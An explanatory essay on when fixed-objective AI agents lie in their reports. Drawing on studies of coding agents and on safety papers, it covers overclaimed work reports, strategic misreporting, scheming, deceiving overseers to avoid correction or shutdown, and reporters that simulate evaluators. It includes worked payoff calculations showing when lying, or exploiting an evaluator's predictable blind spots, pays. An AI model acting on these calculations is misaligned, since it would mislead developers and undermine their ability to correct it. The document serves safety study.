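# Why truthful reporting is only instrumentally useful to a fixed-objective optimiser

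## Agents, objectives and reports: the background

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses among actions. An agent with a fixed objective chooses the action it expects to yield the most of some quantity, such as money, points in a game or the score a grading program gives to a piece of work. The objective is fixed in that the agent does not revise it based on what people want. The agent may know a great deal about what people want, but it uses that knowledge only to predict the results of its actions.

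Some of those actions are messages. A report is any message from the agent about the world, its work or itself that someone else acts on or scores, such as an answer to a question, a progress update or the word "done". *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) models an answer as a decision that the agent makes based on what it observes, where the best answer is the one that maximises expected utility. The truth of a message can affect expected utility either because the objective itself counts truth or because the truth of the message changes what happens next, for instance when somebody checks it. If neither holds, the agent has no reason to prefer a true message to a false one. When the objective does not count truth, truthful reporting is therefore only instrumentally useful, and the agent does it only when it serves the objective.

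A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs commands and works through a programming task largely unattended, then writes an account of what it did. Suppose a developer asks one to fix a bug in a program and make sure the program still passes its tests, which are small checks on how the code behaves. The agent returns the changed code with the message "all tests pass".

The evaluator is the person or program that scores the agent's work and reports. During training it is usually a program, and afterwards it may be the developer who accepts or rejects the result. The overseer is whoever can correct, restrict or stop the agent, such as a developer who can withdraw its access to the code or a company that can retrain it. The same person may be both evaluator and overseer.

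Developers rely heavily on these messages. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, note that developers rarely follow each step an agent takes, and that an agent resuming a job in a new session depends on the records left from an earlier session. They annotated 435 work reports from real sessions and found that 37.24% contained at least one claim that was false or that the agent's own records did not support. This figure does not measure how many of the reports contained lies, which is harder to determine.

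### Truthful and honest

A report is truthful if it matches the facts and honest if it matches what the agent believes. Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difference with a football referee who relies on his linesmen when ruling on offside. The linesmen are right 99% of the time. Once, they wrongly signal offside, and the referee, who trusts them, gives offside. His call is honest but untruthful, even though nobody with the same information could have done better.

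A second referee has linesmen who never make a mistake, but he thinks someone has bribed them. When they correctly report that a goal was onside, he disregards them and rules it out. He is honest too, because he really believes in the bribe. This time his information was accurate, and the error came from his false belief about the linesmen. If he had allowed the goal against his own belief, to please the crowd, his call would have been truthful but dishonest.

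When an agent is asked about a variable Y, its answer y is truthful if Y = y. The answer is honest if, given everything the agent has observed, no other value of Y is more probable according to the agent's own model of the world. An honest answer is therefore a best guess, and the agent may think it is probably wrong. For example, an agent that gives 40% to one value and 30% to each of two others is honest when it asserts the first. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that asking for the probabilities themselves would require a different definition. They represent an AI system's beliefs as a causal model of its environment and take no position on whether such a system has a mind.

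An agent that lacks information may be unable to be truthful, but it can always be honest. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent whose observations settle the question will be truthful exactly when it is honest. A coding agent is close to that position when it reports on a test run whose output it has just read. A false statement about that run is therefore better evidence of dishonesty than a false statement about what caused a bug, which may be a wrong guess.

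The referee example also shows how an objective can produce honesty in an agent that places no value on it. Suppose an infallible video official reviews every call after the match, and the referee earns a reward for each one he got right. His best policy is to announce what he believes, because that gives him the best chance of being right. He is honest even when he turns out to be wrong. His honesty depends on the official's infallible review, and the paper's main theorems show that feedback on behaviour cannot guarantee an honest agent if the checker can err outside training.

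### Training reward and learned goal

Decision theorists stipulate an agent's objective. A language model acquires whatever goals it has through training, and the trained model may not pursue the quantity that training maximises.

Developers first train a language model to predict text. Many then adjust it by reinforcement learning, which *Models Don't "Get Reward"* (Ringer, 2022) describes as a loop. The model makes a batch of attempts at some tasks, and a reward function, which is separate from the model, gives each attempt a number. An optimisation procedure then alters the model's parameters slightly to make high-scoring actions more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The process then repeats with a new batch of attempts.

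The reward can come from a reward model, which is a second network that developers train to predict which outputs people would prefer, or from a program that checks the result. Such checks are practical in mathematics and coding, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that they make the reward model optional. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) describes a coding agent whose reward is the number of test cases passed plus a reward model's score. If the reward model's input includes the agent's closing message, the wording of that message can affect the total.

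Training changes a model according to the reward it receives, whether or not that reward measures what the developers intended. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes a model that earns some reward for a correct answer and some for putting its answer in a box. The problems are too hard for it, so its accuracy stays near zero while its formatting score climbs to the maximum, and it produces confident, neatly boxed wrong answers. We can explain this without supposing that the model wanted reward or knew that there was any.

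Ringer compares reinforcement learning to a breeder who asks a hundred dogs to sit and breeds only from those that do. He thinks this is a better analogy than the common one of a dog that learns to sit because it likes biscuits. After enough generations the breeder's dogs sit on command, though none has ever had a biscuit. The breeder has selected for any disposition that led to sitting. Ringer also recounts an experiment by Langosco and colleagues that shows how far the selected disposition can be from the intended one. They trained an agent on a video game, CoinRun, with a reward for reaching a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level, so the reward favoured "go right" just as strongly as "go to the coin". When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right.

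*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that selecting for something does not show that the products of that selection pursue it. Evolution, for example, selected for genetic fitness but did not produce creatures whose goal is genetic fitness. Turner also predicts that trained agents will not come to value reward primarily, because training can only strengthen patterns of thought that already exist, and an agent has no thoughts about reward early in training. The argument for this prediction is weaker for language models, which are trained on text about reinforcement learning before they undergo any, and the essay leaves their case open.

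Some language models now act on beliefs about reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it internally represents whatever grades it and lets its beliefs about what earns a good grade guide what it does. By this definition, a model that scores well without representing the grader at all is not reward-seeking. The researchers found reward-seeking in versions of OpenAI's o3 model taken from partway through training.

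One cannot tell from a model's high scores what motivates it. Mallen and Shlegeris argue that the same training could equally well produce a model that seeks reward, a model that wants something later and seeks reward as a means to it, or a model with a patchwork of narrower drives that together produce high-scoring behaviour. A follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that models which behave almost identically in training can behave very differently afterwards, depending on what motivated them. None of these models is likely to be a perfect maximiser. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that many current models finish training without ever having tried certain tricks that would have earned reward, so training never reinforced those tricks.

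The argument about fixed objectives therefore applies directly to a reward-seeking model and only indirectly to one that reward merely selected. If a reward-seeking coding agent comes to believe that nobody checks its test claims any more, its reports may change at once, with no further training. For the other kind of model, the argument describes a pressure during training that made higher-scoring reports more common. The resulting behaviour is closer to a habit. Such an agent might write "all tests pass" to a user who doesn't score it, and it might report a failure when a lie would have earned more reward.

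This also changes what a remedy has to achieve. Friedl and colleagues contrast training with mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how rules and payments can get people to reveal private information. Mechanism design typically takes an agent's preferences as given and makes honesty the agent's best choice in a particular situation. The standard example is a sealed-bid auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, so each bidder does best by bidding what the object is worth to them. Training shapes the preferences themselves, and its designers need the resulting honesty to carry over to conversations where it isn't rewarded.

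### Error, omission, misreporting and scheming

Strategic misreporting means giving a report that one believes to be false or misleading because doing so raises one's expected payoff. A false output alone establishes neither the belief nor the motive that this definition requires. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) draws the distinction by cause, since a system can produce a falsehood for many reasons and only some systems select it for its misleading effect.

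Agents often make honest errors in their reports. In one session that Yang and colleagues studied, a user complained that a program could not find its database tables. The agent added code to create them and said that the tables would now exist before anything queried them. The same errors came back after a restart, and the agent then found that its routine discarded every database command because each one began with a comment. It had made a real edit and drawn a false conclusion from it, which looks more like carelessness than deceit. Another agent passed 225 tests, sent its work to the wrong place and reported "Done". Of the 339 disputed claims that Yang and colleagues classified, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved, sometimes alongside real edits and passing checks.

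A report can also mislead without containing a false statement. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review collections of files and compared each final response with the log of what the agent had read. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. It claimed full coverage in 52.8% of these incomplete reviews and did not mention the gap in another 27.5%. The split varied considerably by model. Claude Opus 5 claimed full coverage in 59% of its incomplete reviews and disclosed the gap in the rest. Grok-4.6 claimed full coverage in only 9.8% but did not mention the gap in 65.9%. Counting only explicit false claims would rank Grok-4.6 as the most reliable of the twelve, although it misled its reader more often than Opus 5 did. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) adds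 another form, the true statement framed to mislead, and notes that each form can be strategic or not. Smyth and colleagues make no inference about intent, so their figures don't show how much of the misleading was strategic.

An honest agent can also look dishonest when judged only by a log of its actions. *Truthgate* (2026), a small pilot study, gave a small language model coding tasks whose tests could not all pass. In one version, with twelve runs, the agent seemed from its actions alone to have falsely declared the task done nine times. In all nine, it had edited the contradictory test and said so in its report. It did not hide a failure in any of the study's 36 runs.

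Scheming is behaving well under oversight in order to gain the power to pursue other goals later. A scheming coding agent may so far have reported every result honestly, including failing tests, because a good record will bring it wider access, which it intends to use for something its developers would forbid. Strategic misreporting is different: an agent with a failing test writes "all tests pass" because that message will raise its score on the task.

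Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, distinguishes schemers from models that value reward within the episode for its own sake. An episode is the span of time over which training actively pressures a model to optimise. A schemer cares about what happens after the episode and seeks reward because it expects this to bring power, for itself or for other AI systems. It must also understand that it is a model in training and know what the training rewards. The first coding agent needs only a belief about what the evaluator will reward today. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) defines scheming more broadly, as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals, which would include the first agent if it deliberately conceals what it is after.

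The narrower definition is more useful for setting rewards, because a model that seeks reward and a model that seeks influence after training respond to different things. Mallen and Shlegeris describe a test in which developers credibly offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful. The first model accepts, even knowing that the developers will then try to train the behaviour out. The second has a reason to refuse, to avoid detection. If the developers start rerunning the model's tests and withholding credit for false claims, the first model has a reason to admit a failure. The second was already admitting it, and the new rule does not change its plans.

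## Work out whether a lie pays

Suppose an agent with a fixed objective knows s about its situation and could send a message m. For every response r that the evaluator or overseer might make, it multiplies the value of that response by its probability, and then it adds up the results:

EU(m | s) = Σ P(r | m, s) × U(r, s)

The agent sends the message with the highest total. No term in the sum stands for the truth of m, which can change the total only through the probabilities of the responses. The argument that such an agent will sometimes lie has three premises and a conclusion:

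1. The agent sends whichever report maximises its expected utility, given what it knows.
2. The truth of a report affects that expected utility only through how others respond to the report.
3. In some states, the agent expects the response to a report it believes false to be worth more than the response to any honest report.
4. Therefore, in those states, the agent sends a false report.

Premise 1 applies only to an agent that has thought of the lie, can predict how people will react to it, and acts on a comparison between lying and telling the truth. A model whose training merely made high-scoring reports habitual may not do this. The comparison also depends on the agent's beliefs, which may be wrong. If the agent mistakenly thinks nobody reruns its tests, it will tell a lie that the developer catches. It will also admit a failure it could have hidden if it mistakenly expects a check.

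Premise 2 fails if the objective itself values truth, which is what developers aim for when they train a model to be honest. Even if an objective secures truthful messages, those messages can omit crucial information, as *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) points out. The premise also leaves out the effort of preparing a falsehood, such as forging a test log. If that effort is significant, one should subtract it from the value of the lie.

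Premise 3 holds only if the agent and whoever responds have conflicting interests. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes a game without this conflict, in which a person tells an AI assistant which of two options they prefer and the assistant then tries to maximise that person's payoff. The person's best message is the honest one, since a false message would only make the assistant worse at helping. The exception is a person whose choices are subject to random noise. If they know they would pick the worse option themselves, their best message by that noisy standard is one that misleads the assistant into picking it too. The premise also fails if the responder already knows the facts, or if a lie is likely enough to be caught and the penalty is large enough.

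### Compare the payoffs state by state

To apply the argument to a particular agent, first list the possible states that the agent can tell apart. A coding agent may know that its program works, know that it fails, or not know because it never ran the tests. Then list the reports it could give, including vague ones and silence. For each report in each state, write down the consequences the agent expects, including the reward, any correction or shutdown, and the effect on later tasks. Finally, for each state, find the report whose expected consequences score highest on the agent's objective. If the agent believes that report is false or misleading, expect it to misreport in that state.

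Suppose a grading program gives a coding agent 10 points for reporting "done" and 2 for reporting "failed", and nobody checks either report. If the agent's program fails, lying scores 10 points and telling the truth scores 2, so the agent lies. If the program works, the agent still reports "done" for 10 points, which is now true. Whether the agent is honest therefore depends on whether its program works, even though its objective and character are the same in both cases.

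An obvious remedy is to increase the reward for admitting failure. The table shows what the agent reports at three reward levels for "failed", with the reward for "done" fixed at 10.

| Payment for "failed" | Report when the program works | Report when the program fails |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | "done" (honest) | "done" (lie) |
| 10 | either | either |
| 12 | "failed" (lie) | "failed" (honest) |

If the reward for reporting "failed" is more than 10, the agent will report failure even when it has succeeded. If the reward is exactly 10, the agent has no reason either to lie or to tell the truth.

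No other pair of rewards does better. Suppose the program works 70% of the time, and the agent gets 10 for saying "done" and 2 for saying "not done". An honest agent earns 7.6 on average. An agent that says "done" at random 70% of the time, without looking at the program, earns the same, because the reward depends only on what the agent says, not on whether it is true. An agent that always says "done" earns 10. *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences* (Barton, 2024) gives the general result. If a sender's payoff does not depend on the facts, the sender can always do as well with messages that ignore them, so nothing the receiver does can make the sender strictly prefer an informative report. To make the agent strictly prefer honesty, the developer has to make its payoff depend on whether the program works.

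Ties also arise when nobody has deliberately set the payoffs to produce them. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) describes a group of language model agents that each earn revenue for the tasks they submit and can send one another information for free. An agent earns the same revenue whether it shares the truth, withholds it or manipulates the others. The agents are told to maximise the group's total revenue, which truthful sharing raises. An agent that follows this instruction therefore has a reason to be truthful, while one that cares only about its own revenue has no reason to prefer any of the three options. Comparing payoffs then can't predict what the agent will do, and a slight preference of any kind can decide it. Barton studies senders with a slight dislike of lying and finds that it can support stable communication when there are two possible states, but not always when there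 are more.

Later tasks can also change the result. Suppose the developer sends every failed job back for a second attempt and rewards it on the same terms. An agent with a broken program can say "failed", collect 2, and say "done" next time for another 10. The total of 12 is more than the 10 it would get for lying at once, so the agent admits the failure. But an agent with a working program can collect the same 12 by falsely reporting failure, and the developer learns nothing from either agent's second report. A developer who considered only the broken program would wrongly conclude that second attempts had solved the problem.

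### Reports that affect correction and shutdown

So far, the response to a report has been a payment. An overseer can also correct the agent or switch it off, and the argument that a fixed-objective agent will lie to its overseer comes from work on correction and shutdown.

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain tendencies, including a tendency to protect their own objectives, unless their designers explicitly counteract them. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference presentation, explains why. An agent judges a proposed change to its objective as it judges anything else, by how well the results would serve its current objective. A future self with a different objective would usually serve the current one badly. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later restatement, gives the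 example of a chess robot that resists learning to value checkers because it would then play less chess.

Omohundro allowed for exceptions, which he considered odd. An agent might have an objective that refers to its own stored objective, or might delete part of a long objective to save space. It might also adopt a taste for revenge and reveal it to deter an opponent. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* adds that an agent may accept a changed goal if the likely alternative is shutdown.

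Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler (2025) dispute the main claim in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They argue that an agent that abandons its goal does not thereby fail to take a required means to any goal it has. A critic in the online discussion of the paper replies with a simplified version of one of their examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. On the paper's account, she is never irrational if she doesn't press it, because on the second day she no longer wants a blue wall. The critic answers that she is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still has the goal then and is choosing to defeat it.

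The reply is convincing for a fixed-objective optimiser, because it judges the whole future by its present objective. The dispute also matters less for ordinary misreporting than for resistance to correction. The coding agent that reports "done" for a reward of 10 instead of "failed" for a reward of 2 is pursuing an immediate reward, and would do so even if it were indifferent to what its goals were tomorrow.

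*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) extends the argument about protecting a goal to deceiving people about it. The paper describes an agent that maximises a quantity U and learns that its programmers meant it to maximise something else, U\*. The agent still maximises U, but it now knows that the programmers will try to change its objective if they notice the discrepancy. Such a change would score badly by U, so the agent has a reason to make them believe that U and U\* are the same.

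A designer might add a penalty for deception to U. Soares and colleagues object that the agent would still have its original reason to deceive, and so would have reason to look for ways of misleading the programmers that the penalty's definition of deception does not cover. They compare the penalty to a cooling element fitted to a toaster that burns bread. Their objection applies to an agent that can find these loopholes, and a penalty might still reduce lying in a less capable one.

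They also analyse an agent with a shutdown button. It earns its ordinary task payoff if nobody presses the button and a fixed payoff c for shutting down if somebody does. Let p be the probability that nobody presses it when the agent behaves normally. Suppose that deceiving the programmers raises this probability by δ, but reduces the task payoff by χ, to v. Deception pays if

δ(v − c) > pχ

The left side is what the agent gains by collecting v more often in place of c. The right side is the payoff it loses to deception in the cases where nobody would have pressed the button even if it had been honest. Suppose the ordinary task payoff is 10, and deception reduces it by 1 but raises the chance of avoiding shutdown from 50% to 90%. Deception then has the higher expected payoff whenever the agent gets less than 7.75 for shutting down.

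A high shutdown payoff can instead give the agent a reason to cause shutdown. Suppose the agent can also give up 1 unit of its task payoff to provoke the programmers, which raises the chance that they press the button from 50% to 90%. The agent gains from this whenever c is above 10.25. Soares and colleagues prove in general that the agent acts to prevent shutdown if c is too low and to cause it if c is too high, possibly by doing deliberate harm. In their simple model, they suggest setting c equal to the best task payoff available, so that the agent gains nothing by steering towards either outcome.

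The coding agent's payments can also be too low or too high. In the shutdown case, influencing the button carries a utility penalty, so the agent strictly prefers to leave the programmers alone at any shutdown payoff between 7.75 and 10.25. Saying "done" instead of "failed" carries no penalty, so the coding agent has only a single payment at which it is indifferent between the two reports.

*A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) formally defines the incentive to deceive and illustrates it with a game between an AI system and a human overseer. The system is equally likely to be aligned or unaligned with human preferences, and only the system knows which. It chooses whether to help humans, and the overseer sees that choice and decides whether to shut the system down. The system gets 1 for acting according to its type and −1 for acting against it.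 It gets a further 10 if it stays on and −10 if the overseer shuts it down.

If the system always acts according to its type, the overseer's best policy is to shut down any system that does not help. Under this policy, an unaligned system scores 1 − 10 = −9 if it acts according to its type and −1 + 10 = 9 if it pretends to be aligned. So both types help, and the overseer shuts down neither. The overseer gets 1 for each correct decision and −1 for each mistake, so its score falls from a certain 1 to an average of 0. The system sends no verbal message in this game, but an unaligned system's helpful behaviour misleads the overseer about its type, as a false report would.

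Ward and colleagues' definition of an incentive to deceive applies at an equilibrium, a point where no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The system has an incentive to deceive the overseer about a fact if three conditions hold:

- The system has an incentive to influence the overseer's decision.
- It would have no such incentive if the overseer could observe the fact directly.
- The overseer acts differently from how they would act if they observed the fact.

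Nobody can therefore have an incentive to deceive an overseer about something the overseer already observes. Ward and colleagues also prove that a truthful system is always best for the overseer if the system affects the overseer's payoff only through the overseer's decisions.

The definition does not mention beliefs or intentions, so it can be applied to systems whose beliefs are in dispute. This also makes it broader than strategic misreporting. In another of their examples, a system is rewarded for accurately predicting where a diamond is, and it gives coordinates so precise that the human cannot understand them and has to guess. Under the definition, the system has an incentive to deceive, even though it says nothing false and gains nothing from the human's confusion. Comparing payoffs would suggest a simple remedy, rewarding predictions that the human can read.

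### What a record of honest reports is worth

In another example from Ward and colleagues, the same system is truthful or deceptive depending on circumstances. An AI system helps run a nuclear command post. It can pass on or block an intelligence report that predicts either an attack or no attack, but it has not seen the report's contents. The human wants to launch missiles only if an attack is coming, while the system's objective is to avoid any launch.

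Suppose the human initially thinks an attack is 70% likely. If the system blocks the report, the human will launch, so the system passes the report on because there is a 30% chance that it will prevent a launch. If the human initially thinks an attack is only 30% likely, they won't launch without further information, so the system blocks the report. An observer who watched the system only in tense periods would see it disclose every report and might well call it transparent.

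A coding agent's record can mislead in the same way. Suppose the agent with rewards of 10 and 2 attempts 1,000 tasks and writes a working program for 950 of them. It says "done" every time, so 95% of its reports are true, although it has lied about every failure. An evaluator who checks only the tasks where the program worked will find no false reports.

That perfect record is no evidence that the agent is disposed to be honest. Suppose the evaluator starts out thinking the agent is equally likely to be one that always tells the truth or one that always maximises its payment. Either agent would say "done" after each success, so after 950 true reports the evaluator should still consider the two equally likely. An admitted failure would be much better evidence of honesty, because a payment maximiser that believed nobody was checking would not have admitted it.

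Friedl and colleagues prove a general version of this point about training. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same behaviour is optimal for both in every situation that training covers. If the optimal behaviour for each goal is very different elsewhere, a training method that could produce any capable agent could produce one that pursues the wrong goal there. In one of their examples, an agent learns to judge whether code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. As long as the engineer is right, "give the correct answer" and "give the engineer's answer" earn the same reward. The two goals require different answers only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find. The theorem does not show that the agent will learn the wrong goal, or how likely that is.

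### Whether intelligence brings honesty

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. This claim, the orthogonality thesis, answers the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would understand why honesty matters and so would be honest. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. An agent with this skill could understand that people value honesty and use that understanding to predict which lies they would believe.

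Bostrom's thesis is compatible with there being moral truths. Even if fully grasping them would motivate anyone to act on them, an agent might be an excellent planner but lack the faculty needed to grasp them. The thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and it leaves open how often training will produce a highly capable agent that does not care about truth.

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures whether language models state what they believe when pressured to say something else. Across 27 models from five families, all dating from early 2025 or before, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 87.3%) but less honest (−59.9%). This is some evidence against the idea that models automatically become more honest as they become more capable. It does not show that greater capability causes dishonesty, because computing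 power is only a rough proxy for intelligence and the families differ in other ways.

Intelligence can also lead to honesty because a capable agent may see that people will not deal with it unless they trust it. Bostrom notes that such an agent might adopt keeping its commitments as a final goal, and let others verify that it had done so. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) develops this idea with a machine that wants only to make paperclips. Its programmers become afraid of it and consider turning it off. The machine could promise to look after them, but it would break the promise once it no longer feared them, and they would probably realise this. So it changes its objective to give equal weight to their wishes, because this will lead to more paperclips.

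An agent benefits from adopting an honest objective only if others can observe that objective at least in part. If they can't, the agent does better by claiming to have changed while keeping its old objective. For example, a coding agent whose developers see only its code and messages has little to gain from becoming honest when it could simply appear honest.

### The cost of keeping up a lie

A second objection is that lying takes more work than describing what happened. A liar has to remember the lie, keep later statements consistent with it, and perhaps invent evidence to support it. The payoff comparison should include this extra work. If it reduces the coding agent's payoff by k, a false "done" is worth 10 − k. Reporting "failed" is worth 2, so the agent lies as long as k is below 8.

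The size of k depends on the case. If an agent's session ends when it says "done", saying so falsely takes no more effort than saying so truthfully. If the developer will spend the next month building on the program and asking the agent how each part behaved under test, the agent has to invent a consistent history, which the program may contradict. An agent can also avoid much of this work by leaving the failure out of its report, since an omission needs no supporting story.

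The risk of lying also depends on the agent's ability. In the story told by Miller and colleagues, the machine considers pretending to change its objective but decides against it because, at its current level of intelligence, it would be too likely to get caught by the programmers. Fooling them would have been its best option, had it been able to. A more capable machine in the same position might have chosen to lie, so the difficulty of lying gives less protection as agents improve.

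A cost of lying makes payments easier to set for as long as it lasts. Suppose "done" pays the coding agent 10 and any false report costs it 3. When the program fails, a false "done" is worth 7, so the agent is honest if "failed" pays more than 7. When the program works, a false "failed" is worth 3 less than its payment, so the agent is honest if "failed" pays less than 13. Any payment for "failed" between 7 and 13 therefore makes honesty strictly best in both states. If the cost of lying falls to 1, the range narrows to between 9 and 11, and a payment of 8, which used to be safe, now makes the agent lie about its failures.

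## Find out what the evaluator cannot see

To make a coding agent strictly prefer honesty, the developer has to reward it according to whether its program works. In practice, the reward depends on whether an evaluator, either the developer or a grading program, judges that the agent's program works. An agent that maximises its reward then sends the report the evaluator is most likely to judge true. This is usually the report the agent believes, but not when the agent can tell that the evaluator will get something wrong.

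Suppose a developer asks an agent whether its program has any bugs, and gives it 10 points if the answer matches the developer's own verdict and none otherwise. The agent is 95% sure that the program loses data when two people save a file at the same moment. But the developer always tests with one user, and the agent is 90% sure that the developer will find nothing. Denying the bug therefore earns 9 points on average and admitting it earns 1, even though the developer checks the answer.

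### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) asks how to train a model to report what it knows when the people training it cannot check the answers. Its example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. People can watch the room through a camera but don't know how to operate the machinery. A predictor within the system forecasts what the camera will show if a proposed sequence of actions is carried out. The system then searches for actions whose forecast video looks good to people.

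Some of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would look as good as one of a safe diamond. But to forecast that video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

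People can train the reporter only on questions they can answer themselves. They might use scenes in which a weak AI system runs the vault, so that any theft or tampering is obvious. Two very different reporters would get all of these questions right:

- The direct translator looks up what the predictor has worked out and puts it in human terms. If the predictor stores what is at every point in space, the direct translator finds the diamond's position and reports whether it is inside the vault.
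- The human simulator takes the video and the actions, works out what a person would conclude from them, and gives that as its answer.

After a theft that no person could detect, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is safe. Their training scores are identical, so nobody can tell from the scores which one training has produced. If the people labelling the scenes make a mistake, the human simulator scores higher, because it reproduces the mistake.

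More cameras would catch some tampering. Christiano and colleagues favour many independent sensors but do not want to rely on them, because a sufficiently sophisticated system might find plans that defeat them all.

The Alignment Research Center, which published the problem, then offered prizes for training methods that would produce the direct translator. *ELK prize results* reports that the Center received 197 proposals, awarded $274,000 and had a counterexample to each main family of proposals. Some entrants suggested rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, since the human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video is the same. But a reporter could use that state as a source of random numbers and vary its answers without making them truer. Another idea was to penalise a reporter whose answers change abruptly when the predictor's state changes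 slightly. This could penalise the direct translator, because the predictor might store facts as sentences, and inserting "not" into a sentence is a small change with a large effect on its meaning. The Center wanted a method that works even in the worst case, so a counterexample does not show that a method would usually fail.

### Whether the reporter is trying to please

The undated post *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* argues that the human simulator answers wrongly because it has learned to reason for itself, much as a person would, and not because it wants to look good to people, as the problem is commonly read. Reasoning for itself may be easier to learn than extracting answers from a huge predictor that uses unfamiliar concepts. This reporter then fails on hard questions because training on questions that people can answer never taught it to answer harder ones. The post adds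 that if the training labels contain no mistakes, a model gains little by learning to predict what people think instead of working out the answer.

On this reading, the reporter's false statement about the diamond is an honest error. A larger reward for truth would not help, because the reporter is already giving its best answer. The developers would need to get it to use what the predictor has worked out. The post concedes, though, that the more the labels reflect human biases, the more likely a model is to learn to predict what people think. Its objection is therefore strongest where evaluators make no mistakes. It also applies poorly to a coding agent that has just read a failed test's output, since that agent already has the information it needs.

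### Random and predictable mistakes

Friedl and colleagues state the problem mathematically for any evaluator, human or automatic. The evaluator forms a best guess about the answer from what it can observe. The agent gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches that guess and 0 if it doesn't. They use the term "evaluation simulator" for an agent that always gives the evaluator's best guess. Whether an honest agent can get as much reward depends on the kind of mistakes the evaluator makes.

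Random mistakes may leave honesty optimal. Suppose a developer carelessly enters the wrong verdict for one program in ten, regardless of what the program is like. An agent that is 80% sure its program has a bug earns 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 on average if it says so, and 0.26 if it denies it. The mistakes lower the reward for honesty, but lying still earns less. A human simulator gains nothing from them either, because it cannot predict which labels will be wrong unless it memorises them individually.

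Friedl and colleagues call a mistake learnable if, somewhere in training, the best guess about what the evaluator will conclude differs from the best guess about the truth, given what the agent observes. They prove (Theorem 5.1) that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. A robustly capable agent is one that behaves optimally for its reward in every variation of its environment. Such an agent reports what it expects the evaluator to conclude, even when it believes something else, because that earns the most reward. It may still be honest about everything the evaluator judges well, since a single dishonest answer makes an agent dishonest by their definition.

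How predictable the evaluator's mistakes are matters more than how many there are. If a developer is right 99% of the time and the other 1% all involve programs with two simultaneous users, the agent can learn to predict the mistakes. A careless developer who is wrong 10% of the time, but at random, gives the agent no reason to lie.

An evaluator can also make learnable mistakes by tending to err in one direction, even if nobody can predict the individual errors. Suppose a developer never finds a bug in a sound program but misses 40% of real bugs at random. If the agent is 80% sure that its program has a bug, the developer will find one with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%, so denying the bug pays slightly better. If the agent is 90% sure, that probability is 54%, and honesty pays. Let b be the agent's probability that there is a bug and m the share of bugs that the developer misses. Admitting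 the bug pays better only if

b(1 − m) > 1/2

A developer who misses half of all bugs or more therefore never makes admitting one the better choice.

Theorem 5.2 concerns an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations. Friedl and colleagues prove that training may still produce an evaluation simulator if the training is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable in the training situations. The proof relies on the ambiguity described earlier between giving the correct answer and giving the evaluator's answer, so even perfect feedback in training cannot guarantee an honest agent.

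### What the theorems leave open

Theorem 5.1 holds for almost all environments in which the agent makes one decision for one reward, the best decision depends on circumstances, and the decision affects the reward only directly, not through other variables. The theorem does not cover an agent that can edit the evidence before the evaluator looks at it. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, and that the evaluator reasons perfectly from what it sees. They acknowledge that the assumption about the evaluator is too optimistic.

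Theorem 5.2 does not show that training will produce an evaluation simulator, or how often it might. Indifference means that, as far as the developers know, the training algorithm could return either kind of agent. But real training favours some solutions over others. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that neural networks learn simple patterns first, and that strong models trained on a weaker model's flawed labels avoid some of its mistakes. If answering honestly is a simpler pattern than imitating the evaluator, training may favour it. However, the strong models copied other mistakes, and Harris and colleagues think systematic errors, such as rewarding agreement with the user, are the most likely to persist.

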